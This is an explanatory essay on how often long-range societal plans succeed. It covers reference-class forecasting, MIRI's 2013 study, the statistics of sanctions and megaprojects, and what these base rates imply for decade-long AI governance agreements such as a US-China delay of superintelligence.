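# How often long-range societal plans succeed, and what the record implies for AI strategy

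## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on rival governments holding AI development to an agreed course for ten years or longer. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China together delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for a delay that could last decades. Whether such a plan would work depends partly on its details, such as how inspectors would track computer chips. It also depends on how often people carry out plans of this size and length, whatever their subject. Governments and movements have attempted many such plans, so there is a record to consult.

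A long-range societal plan is an attempt to bring one or many societies to a stated goal over roughly ten years or more. Rail tunnels, national development plans, constitutions and arms treaties all count, because in each case somebody set a goal and organised other people to reach it. Forecasts do not count, since they can come true without anyone acting on them. Gradual trends such as urbanisation and unplanned changes such as the social effects of the printing press do not count either.

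### Four senses of success

People who call a plan a success may mean different things, and the success rate depends heavily on which they mean. *Delivery* means the planners built, signed or enacted what they set out to, whether or not it did what they hoped. *Goal attainment* means they reached the stated aim, by the stated date if there was one. *Counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the plan. *Durability* is how long the result lasted.

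China's one-child policy does well on some of these and badly or doubtfully on others. The government introduced it around 1980 to slow population growth and enforced it for decades, so delivery is not in dispute. Births per woman fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980 and later to 1.63, according to figures discussed in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013), an email exchange about long-range planning. About three quarters of the decline therefore came before the policy could have had much effect, and Sinick suspected that most of the rest would have happened anyway. As for durability, the one-child limit ended in 2016, but fertility has stayed low.

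A plan can be delivered and then fail much sooner than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the AI 2040 plan, gives the example of the nuclear deal with Iran, which governments negotiated and signed but which barely lasted two years.

A plan could succeed in all four senses and still leave people worse off, because none of them covers whether the goal was worth reaching. Sinick guessed, without much confidence, that the one-child policy did more harm than good, citing human rights violations and the selection of boys over girls.

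### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

The basic tools for learning from past cases come from *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. In one of their examples, a publisher estimates how many copies a new novel will sell. The publisher knows the book's author, style and plot, and may also know how novels of the same sort have sold. Those earlier novels are the *reference class*, the group of past cases with which a new case is compared. The *base rate* is the share of them that had a given outcome, such as sales above 15,000 copies. Taking the *outside view* means judging the new novel by that record instead of by its own details. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "external approach".

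They did not want the publisher to throw away the personal impression of the book. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class and moves toward the impression only as far as the publisher's accuracy justifies:

estimate = class average + ρ × (impression − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. A publisher with no record of past predictions can estimate how often they would pick the better seller of two manuscripts, call that share *p*, and use 2*p* − 1 as a rough value for ρ. Suppose the publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the publisher picks the better seller 80% of the time. Then ρ is about 0.6, and the estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. A publisher who picked no better than chance should predict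 4,000 for every book.

For societal plans, the formula gives the base rate definite but limited weight. An expert who has studied a proposed treaty closely may be right to rate its chances above the average for treaties. How far above depends on how well that kind of study has predicted results before, and hardly anyone has a record of predictions to check for plans that run over decades. Knowing the particular case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one would think. Kahneman and Tversky calculated that, under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 between predictions and outcomes leaves the range for a single book 92% as wide as the range for its whole class.

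Choosing the reference class is a matter of judgment. When forecasting a new book's sales, the most natural comparison is with the author's other books, but its sales could easily fall outside their range. Statistics on all hardcover novels would be solid, but the group is too mixed for them to mean much. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise. When cases look too different to compare, they suggested changing the quantity measured. For example, development projects in unrelated technologies can be compared by the percentage each ran over its budget. Similarly, a canal and a treaty can be compared by whether each reached its stated goal, though this measure favors planners who set easy goals.

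The same report introduced the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even with long experience of similar projects running over. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to people thinking through the parts of the task at hand and ignoring how similar projects went. A building opens on time only if no materials arrive late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. Planners who add a margin for delay usually add too little because they stay anchored to their original estimate. Wishful thinking doesn't fully explain the error, which often persists when planners are penalized for guessing low.

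Ignorance of the record does not explain it either. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, described people who believe their predictions are generally too optimistic and still make an optimistic prediction about the next task. If that is right, telling planners the base rate will not do much unless they also accept that it applies to them.

Kahneman and Tversky saw that all of this is hard to apply to the far future. In long-term forecasting, they wrote, directly relevant data on the distribution of outcomes are always missing, because the outcomes have not happened yet. They suggested starting from present data and adjusting. To guess England's share of the world market for a new kind of urban transport in 2000, for instance, one could start from England's current share in other technologies and correct for the trend in its trade. They also said that nobody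 had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. A base rate from past treaties or national plans likewise needs some adjustment before it can be applied to the 2030s, and the adjustment brings back some of the guesswork that the outside view was supposed to remove.

### The 2013 MIRI study

The question of how well people plan decades ahead came into AI strategy through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to help build the best case for an objection to MIRI's work. The objection was that even if AI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of the century, it is hard to see how anyone could know so far ahead what to do about it. A similar question from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had prompted the project, although his own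 doubt turned out to rest on a belief that AI was centuries away.

Muehlhauser's hypothesis was that it is very hard to push a particular distant event in a good direction by highly targeted action today. Such action might have no lasting effect, miss its mark, or backfire. From the beginning, he meant the historical record to inform the choice of strategy. If the record supported the hypothesis, narrowly aimed work such as MIRI's mathematical research would look less promising, and broad work such as improving how institutions make decisions would look better.

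*"Can we know what to do about AI?": An Introduction* (Sinick, 2013) lists eleven possible examples of people looking ten or more years ahead and acting on what they foresaw. The main findings in MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) come from three of these examples.

One was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and resource depletion that is widely remembered as a failed prophecy of doom. Sinick at first agreed with that view. Its authors were all about 31 or younger, had no credentials in long-term forecasting, and seemed to have missed the obvious point that people can substitute one resource for another. Sinick declared the investigation complete, but Muehlhauser objected that they still did not know whether the book's analysis had actually been wrong. Sinick then read most of the book and found that it discusses substitution at length. Its central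 claim is conditional: if exponential growth in resource use continues, a societal collapse is likely by 2100. Sinick now thought the book was careful and held to high standards, and MIRI reported that the book made no significant predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

This is perhaps the most useful part of the study, because a researcher who scored historical cases by their reputations would have recorded this one as a failure, and Sinick nearly did. The case offers little evidence about plans, however, because the book makes no explicit policy recommendations and Sinick never established whether anyone had carried out policies based on it.

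In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. He got the physics right, and according to MIRI, scientists still use the same equation to relate carbon dioxide to warming. But he was badly wrong about how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity. Few people paid attention at the time. If they had, and had burned more coal for humanitarian reasons, they would probably have done harm. Sinick took the case as a reason to be less hopeful about the value of predicting the far future. That seems fair, though the harm is hypothetical and nobody made a plan.

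The third finding concerned Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression, and he tried to interest American union leaders in resisting it. Sinick judged these views naive in hindsight and thought Wiener had relied too much on one line of argument and had not revised it as evidence came in. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, challenged the last criticism in the comments on MIRI's summary. Dai asked what evidence should have changed Wiener's mind before he died in 1964, and pointed out that a later article by Wiener on the social consequences of automation no longer mentioned unemployment. Sinick replied that there may not have been good reasons for that criticism.

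Sinick learned less from the other cases. He set aside Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of reactor safety because it consisted of many small technical predictions. He also set aside the physicist Leo Szilard's decision to keep a patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis, because the danger was already plain. Cold War plans to win decades later, for example through better education, were impossible to connect to the outcome. The one-child policy would have taken many more hours to study, as would the most striking success story on the list. In that story, a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up in India apparently had no effect for ten years, then shaped the country's recovery from its 1991 financial crisis. The economist Lant Pritchett had valued that recovery in the trillions of dollars, but Sinick found no source that could confirm the think tank's part in it.

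MIRI drew no confident conclusion, explaining that it had chosen to publish after only a few cases to get feedback. More cases of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, pointed out in the first comment on Sinick's introduction that many of the examples were famous because they had been prescient or influential, which made the ratio of successes to failures among them "almost meaningless". Sinick answered that the project was not simply counting successes and failures. Shulman had allowed that systematic differences between the two groups could still be interesting, but a handful of half-investigated cases could not reveal those either. Another reader proposed defining a field in advance and studying every long-term prediction in it, or the first hundred studies that a database search returned. A third asked why the list left out obvious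 long-term schemes such as the Soviet five-year plans and the peace settlements of Westphalia, Vienna and Versailles.

That last complaint is about the study's main weakness as evidence about societal plans. Its three main cases are a book of conditional projections, a scientific estimate and a warning, and only Wiener tried to organise other people, on a small scale. MIRI also asked Sinick for a companion study, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), on how governments had dealt with past events comparable to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts returned to the original question in *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*, with twenty more leads.

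By 2026 the AI plans under discussion had also changed, from research that might be useful decades later to agreements that governments would have to reach soon and then keep. A narrow-window strategy is an AI strategy that works only if many actors take coordinated steps within a limited period. For a US-China deal, Astral Codex Ten puts that period at a decade or two, after which the agreement may have collapsed, one side may have built dangerous AI on hidden chips, or hardware may have become so cheap that inspectors can no longer find everyone able to build such AI.

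## How a success rate is built from historical cases

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into *reference class forecasting*, a method for estimating quantities such as cost overruns. Estimating a success rate for treaties or national plans requires more decisions, because it is usually harder to establish whether a treaty worked than what a bridge cost. The researcher has to choose a class of cases, list its members, define success and set a deadline for it, score each case, and estimate the rate and its uncertainty.

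Economic sanctions illustrate the difficulties because two teams have counted them and a critic has reviewed one of the counts case by case. Most sanctions end within a few years, so they are not long-range plans, but researchers who count longer efforts face the same choices.

### Choosing and listing the cases

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg recommended a compromise between broad and narrow classes of cases, as did Kahneman and Tversky. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi chose a broad class for *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (2014). It covered every case in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policies. They searched news archives for words such as "embargo", summarized each candidate, and discarded those that did not meet the definition, which left 1,412 cases.

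The definition of a single case is partly a convention. When the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, Morgan and colleagues counted two cases, one for each target. If a threat goes unmentioned for a year, they close the case, and a later threat opens a new one, so one long, unsuccessful campaign can be recorded as several failures. American laws also threaten sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism. Counting every country that complied as a success would have made threats look far more effective than they are, so Morgan and colleagues left those countries out.

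Cases can also be too closely related to count separately. Of the 186 cases from 2000 to 2005 that were not about trade, 71 were American threats against members of the new International Criminal Court. For estimating a success rate, these are closer to one campaign than to 71 independent attempts.

The list should include forgotten failures. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough, or went well enough, to leave a record. A treaty that negotiators abandoned after a year may not have a name. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), called finding past projects with valid data the hardest and most time-consuming part of the method.

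Fame can also bias a list toward failures. Early research on sanctions consisted mostly of studies of single prominent cases, which, according to Morgan and colleagues, were prominent because they had dragged on without success. The early researchers concluded that sanctions do not work. They had missed less visible successes, including cases in which the target gave way before any sanctions began. Under a broad definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes in the later count came at the threat stage.

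A list of cases drawn from memory may overstate or understate how often plans succeed, and it is hard to tell which from the list alone. This is a problem in the dispute over the record of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, because people on both sides have picked their own examples. The remedy, as one of MIRI's readers suggested, is to choose cases by a rule, such as taking every treaty in a register. However, archives are also biased. Morgan and colleagues warned that their search was more likely to find cases involving the United States.

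### Deciding what counts as success

Morgan and colleagues tried three definitions of success on the same data, and calculated each rate twice.

| What counts as success | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The sender gets more of what it wanted than the target does | 32.2% | 44% |
| The target gives way, or the sides negotiate a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |

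One could cite this dataset to show that sanctions fail nearly three times in four or that they work more often than not.

The two columns differ in how they treat 388 cases that were ongoing or whose outcome the researchers could not determine. Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation stops before the outcome is known. Counting such cases as failures makes the rate too low if some later succeed, while dropping them makes it too high if successes tend to come sooner than failures. It would be fairer to score every case at the same age, say ten years after it began, and leave out younger ones. Morgan and colleagues had planned to extend their data to 2010 but stopped at 2005, partly because many recent cases were unresolved.

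The same case can count as a failure or a success depending on when it is scored. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on Rhodesia's white minority government in 1965, and for years writers cited the case as proof that sanctions do not work. After white rule ended in 1979, others began citing the sanctions as a success.

Planners also change their goals midway. Suppose a government promises 1,000 km of railway by 2030, cuts the target to 600 km in 2028, and builds 650 km. It has beaten the revised target but fallen 350 km short of the original. The safest practice is to score against the original goal and record the revision separately, though this penalizes planners who changed course for good reasons.

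Even a social movement's original goal may be a poor guide to whether it succeeded. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) describes the Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for pensions for older Americans. Its plan never passed, but the Roosevelt government responded to the cause by enacting Social Security in 1935. A researcher could count the movement as a failure because its plan didn't become law, or as a success because older people got pensions.

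Coders then have to apply the definition to each case. Morgan and colleagues had coders rate how far each side got what it wanted on a ten-point scale. One coder might give the sender an 8 and the target a 6, while another gave them a 4 and a 3. But the coders nearly always agreed on which side had done better, which suggests that coarse judgments about historical cases are more trustworthy than fine ones.

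### Reaching a goal and causing it

None of the rates in the table shows how often sanctions caused the result. In an earlier study, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott tried to account for this. They scored each of 115 cases from 1 to 4 on how far the sender reached its goals, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. Forty cases, about a third, met that threshold.

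Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He counted sanctions as successful only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He found that force had settled 18 of the cases. In 1948, for example, India put economic pressure on the state of Hyderabad, but its army then conquered the state in four days. Pape found no meaningful concession in eight other cases, classed six as trade disputes, and judged three impossible to decide. The success rate fell to about 4%.

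That figure is probably too low. Pape rechecked the claimed successes but not the 75 recorded failures, so corrections could only lower the rate. He also asked what sanctions achieve independently of force, and gave them little credit where the two might have worked together. Elliott disputed his findings, but Pape stood by them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Still, cases like Hyderabad are hard to defend as successes of economic pressure, and the exchange shows how far a success rate can fall when a researcher asks whether sanctions caused the outcome.

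Sometimes a third factor explains both the effort and the result. Suh cites research by Soule and colleagues on whether the American women's movement increased legislative support for women's issues between 1956 and 1979. The movement's activity and legislative support rose together, and the researchers traced both to the growing number of women in paid work. A success rate based on whether goals were met includes successes like this that would have happened anyway. It also doesn't count plans as successes if they did some good but fell short of their goals.

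### Estimating a rate from few cases

Suppose a researcher has found ten comparable plans, of which two succeeded. The raw share is 20%, but ten cases are too few to pin down the underlying rate. A common approach starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing the data. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

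For two successes in ten, this gives 3/12, or 25%. On these assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between roughly 6% and 52% (the 95% interval). The ten cases could therefore come from a kind of plan that almost always fails or from one that works about half the time.

Suppose the researcher then finds ten more plans in an archive, all forgotten failures. The estimate drops to 3/22, or about 14%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 30%. The first interval did not account for missing failures, because it covers only chance variation in a small sample and assumes that the cases are representative and independent.

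With so few cases, the prior also matters. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which is why the estimate was 25% instead of 20%. Someone with good reason to think success is rare might instead add one success and nine failures to the original ten cases, which would give 3/20, or 15%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric dam, suggests that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to start with. That number was meant for measures such as cost overruns, where each project supplies a percentage. A yes-or-no outcome carries less information. With six successes in 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from about 10% to 37%.

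Calculating the interval is better than guessing it. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people name a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

The last step is to adjust the rate for the plan at hand, for example with the correlation formula in the previous section. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2017) warns that adjusting can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove, and recommends adjusting only where strong evidence shows that the project is better or worse than its predecessors.

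### Things that last until they end

A treaty in force has no finishing line, so the useful question is how long it lasts. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something still in force ends. If that chance stays the same however old the thing is, the share surviving after *t* years is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the *half-life*, the time by which half of the group has ended. With a half-life of ten years, half survive for ten years, a quarter for twenty, and an eighth for thirty.

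Censoring, which occurs when a case has not yet ended, also affects estimates of how long cases last. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions cases lasted 2.43 years on average, but noted that this is an underestimate because it excludes ongoing cases. In a hypothetical set of five treaties, three ended after 5, 10 and 15 years, and two are still in force after 30 and 40. Averaging the three that ended gives a lifespan of ten years. A better method divides the number of endings by the total years all five treaties spent in force, which gives a hazard rate of 3/100, or 3% a year. The half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the hazard rate, 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years.

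The hazard seems to be constant for some institutions. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found a half-life of about a decade, regardless of age or line of business. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found the same half-life for the reigns of Chinese emperors over two thousand years. An emperor who had ruled for twenty years was no more likely to lose the throne in the next year than one who had just taken it.

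For whole states, the evidence conflicts on whether the risk of ending is constant over time. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found that the lifetimes of empires fit a constant hazard, with a typical time-scale of 300 years. But researchers writing on the website Resilience reported from a larger dataset that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. If they are right, a constant rate fitted to the average lifespan makes young states look more fragile than they are. The constant rate is therefore an assumption to check for each kind of institution, including constitutions, whose lifespans researchers have studied in the same way.

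### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and their success rates differ. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 52% of the time when they were meant to destabilize a government and 25% of the time when they sought a major non-military policy change. Under the strict definition used by Morgan and colleagues, sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when several countries imposed them together and 31% of the time when one country acted alone. Someone forecasting joint sanctions aimed at a major non-military policy change could start from either 25% or 51%.

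The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule often fails to identify a single class, because two classes can overlap without either being narrower, and the cases they share may be too few to give reliable statistics. The narrowest possible class contains only the case being predicted, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects people who regard probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they must still decide which statistics should guide their beliefs.

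A US-China agreement on AI is at once an arms control treaty, a deal between rivals, a restraint on a technology, and a plan meant to last more than ten years. Nobody can test which of these groupings gives the best prediction for a single agreement, unlike an insurer, who can compare ways of grouping customers across thousands of predictions.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, objected that people use the term "outside view" too loosely. People around him applied it to reference classes, but also to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not apply to the other practices, and he thought people were using that evidence to make their intuitions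 seem more authoritative. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

Kokotajlo also separated reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. "Arms treaties of this type lasted ten years in 40% of cases" would be a statement about a reference class, while "An AI treaty would be like the ban on chemical weapons" is an analogy. Calling the analogy the outside view doesn't make it stronger evidence.

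One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking speakers what they mean is better than banning the term. Another agreed that the label can overstate the strength of an argument but kept using it for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his original advice. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since he had no objection to reference classes themselves.

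A forecaster can use several reference classes instead of choosing one. If their success rates are similar, the choice hardly matters. If the rates differ, the forecaster can weight each class by how closely it resembles the case. Suppose three classes have success rates of 50%, 25% and 10%. Weights of 20%, 50% and 30% give an estimate of about 26%, while weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give about 35%. The weights are a matter of judgment, and Kokotajlo criticized forecasters who blend methods by intuition and present this as the lesson of forecasting research. Publishing the separate rates alongside the combined estimate at least lets readers apply their own weights.

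Forecasters can also state the classes and weights before looking up the outcomes, so that they cannot pick whichever class supports the answer they want. This works better for obscure cases than for famous ones, because anyone choosing a class of arms treaties, for example, already knows roughly how the best-known treaties turned out.

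## Megaprojects

Megaprojects are ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take years to build, such as high-speed railways, dams, the Olympic Games and national computer systems. Many take less than ten years, so not all are long-range societal plans in the full sense. But planners normally write down a budget, an opening date and the expected benefits before work begins, and auditors often check the results. Researchers therefore have far more cases with a stated goal and a measured outcome than they have for treaties or social movements.

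Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have built what is probably the largest collection of such cases, with more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* According to *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), the team took estimated and actual costs from project owners' accounts and from public documents such as auditors' reports, and rejected interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles as unreliable. They used the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building, as the starting point and adjusted for inflation.

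This left 11,011 projects whose costs could be compared on the same basis, worth nearly $5 trillion in total. Almost half are IT projects and another fifth are roads. Many are much too small to be megaprojects, since the average size for some types is as low as $35 million.

### Three success rates from one database

About 48% of the projects came in on budget. About 8.5% were on budget and on time, Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023). Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to Flyvbjerg in Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*. The database has since grown to more than 22,000 projects, and the share that met all three goals is still about 0.5%, according to Alexander Budzier in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

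Out of 1,000 projects, about 480 stay within budget, 85 of those also finish on time, and 5 of those 85 also bring the promised benefits. As with sanctions, the success rate depends on how success is defined.

Nearly all the projects in these comparisons were built, because a project has a final cost only once it is finished. The lowest rate, 0.5%, is the share that met their goals under a strict test. A railway that opens a month late fails that test, as does a financial disaster. The database can't show how often planners give up before finishing, which is a common way for treaties and national plans to fail.

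The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France was completed but failed badly on cost and benefits. Flyvbjerg (2014) reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that construction cost 80% more than planned and that revenue was half the forecast. Passengers like the service, but a later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

In the same paper Flyvbjerg estimated that one megaproject in a thousand succeeds. He reasoned that about one in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule, and one in ten delivers its benefits, and then multiplied:

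0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Doubling each chance to two in ten would still give only eight successes in a thousand. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, and they aren't, because delays raise costs and postpone benefits. If the same well-run tenth of projects met all three targets, the success rate would be one in ten, a hundred times Flyvbjerg's estimate of one in a thousand. The observed rate of 0.5% is five times his estimate, but it isn't a clean test of the calculation. The database includes many smaller projects, and about half the projects in it met their budgets, whereas the calculation assumes one in ten.

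These rates don't show whether the projects were worth building. Chapman's *Project delivery performance* (2024) used public records to study all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Of those with data, 42% came in on or under budget, 93% had benefits that exceeded their costs, and 37% did both. Two thirds had a lower ratio of benefits to costs than planners had forecast. Most of these roads therefore fell short of their forecasts but were still worth building. The benefit figures rest partly on revised forecasts made one or five years after opening, and English roads may be an unusually favorable case.

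### Which projects run over budget

Average overruns range from almost nothing to more than triple the original budget, as these figures from Flyvbjerg and colleagues show.

| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
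| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have almost the same average overrun, but IT projects are only half as likely to go more than 50% over budget. A minority of IT projects must therefore have very large overruns. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six ran over by 200% on average, so the other five sixths must have finished slightly under budget on average.

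Statisticians say that such a distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. The 2026 paper describes the tail with a Pareto distribution. If *x* is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, the share of projects above *x* shrinks in proportion to

x^(−α)

A smaller α means a fatter tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated α at 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects taken together, and at 0.97 for everything else. With an α of 0.97, about half the projects that reach a given ratio in the tail also reach twice that ratio, compared with about one in six when α is 2.63.

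When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of past overruns is then a poor guide to the next project, because a single extreme overrun can shift it a long way. The estimate of 0.97 is so close to 1 that slightly different data could push it above the threshold, which would imply a finite average. But even at 1.1, the average of past overruns would be about as poor a guide.

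Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the differences between project types mainly by *modularity*, or how much of a project consists of repeated, standard parts. A solar farm is one small unit, the solar cell, repeated many times. Its builders get better by repeating the same job, and a mistake in one part seldom spreads to the rest. Most nuclear plants and large dams are custom-built for their sites. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production, while the cost of nuclear plants has generally risen as countries built more of them.

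Speed probably helps too, because long projects leave more time for prices, governments and plans to change. In an earlier study of major construction projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that each extra year between the decision to build and completion was associated with a cost overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher.

The statistical test of modularity in the 2026 paper is weak. Modularity has no accepted measure, so the researchers classed the four project types with the lowest overruns as modular and compared them with the other nineteen. The modular group ran 12% over budget on average and the rest 54%, but choosing the group by its low overruns guaranteed a gap. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 projects in the modular group, and they perform almost exactly like roads, which are outside it. The researchers ask others to repeat the test with new data.

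If modularity does matter, most societal plans are less likely to succeed, because countries can't learn to write constitutions or make treaties with rivals by doing so repeatedly.

### Why the estimates are too low

Part of the explanation is the planning fallacy, which leads planners to underestimate costs in good faith. Flyvbjerg adds *uniqueness bias*, the tendency of planners to see their project as so unusual that they can't learn from others. He and his colleagues returned to this bias in *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025).

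Planners and politicians also mislead people on purpose, which Flyvbjerg calls *strategic misrepresentation*. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described this openly in a 2013 newspaper column about a transport terminal that was $300 million over budget. In civic projects, Brown wrote, "the first budget is really just a down payment", and the idea is to start digging and make the hole so big that somebody has to find the money to fill it.

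Selection makes both problems worse. Governments choose among competing proposals, and the ones that look best on paper tend to be those with the most understated costs and overstated benefits. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the unfittest". Selection can cause overruns even when the estimates are honest. Suppose three rail lines would each cost $10 billion, and engineers estimate $8 billion, $10 billion and $12 billion. The estimates are right on average, but a government that picks the line with the lowest estimate will go 25% over budget. The same can happen when a government or donor chooses among long-range plans, because the plan that looks most likely to work may be the one with the most optimistic assumptions.

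Other researchers, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, doubt that bias explains so much and attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that large projects use teams, whose members may correct one another. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies. Most of those that examined optimism considered it a plausible cause of overruns, but some found no sign of it and others found pessimism.

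Flyvbjerg's main argument that overruns are not honest errors is that they stayed high for 70 years, whereas people making honest mistakes should have learned from them. Chapman countered that English road schemes that started construction by 2007 ran 18% over budget on average, while those that started later came in 11% under. If persistent overruns are evidence of bias, this improvement is evidence that better methods and management can make a large difference. Selection also weakens Flyvbjerg's argument, because it can produce overruns decade after decade even when the original estimates are unbiased.

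### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which has four steps:

1. Collect past projects of the same kind.
2. Work out how far each one ran over its estimate, and arrange the overruns in order.
3. Decide what chance of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Read off the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the new estimate.

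Let F(*x*) be the share of past projects with an overrun of *x* or less, and let *p* be the acceptable chance of going over budget. The *uplift* is the value *u* for which F(*u*) = 1 − *p*, and the new budget is the original estimate multiplied by 1 + *u*.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* applies this to hydroelectric dams, using 274 past projects. About half of them ran over by 40% or less, so a planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget should add roughly 40%. To cut that chance to 20%, the planner would have to add 104%, which means budgeting $2.04 billion for a dam that engineers expect to cost $1 billion.

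Uplifts vary as much as the overruns they are based on. The uplift that leaves a 20% chance of going over budget is 44% in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* and 202% for nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019). Using any of these uplifts means assuming that the new project is about as risky as the old ones.

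Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so planners have drawn comparisons with projects in other fields. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes a mixed class of nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects, chosen because they were similarly new and complex. These projects give planners a starting estimate, but with no fusion plants to check against, planners can't tell whether they chose the right comparisons. This exercise is probably the closest engineering parallel to forecasting an unprecedented treaty.

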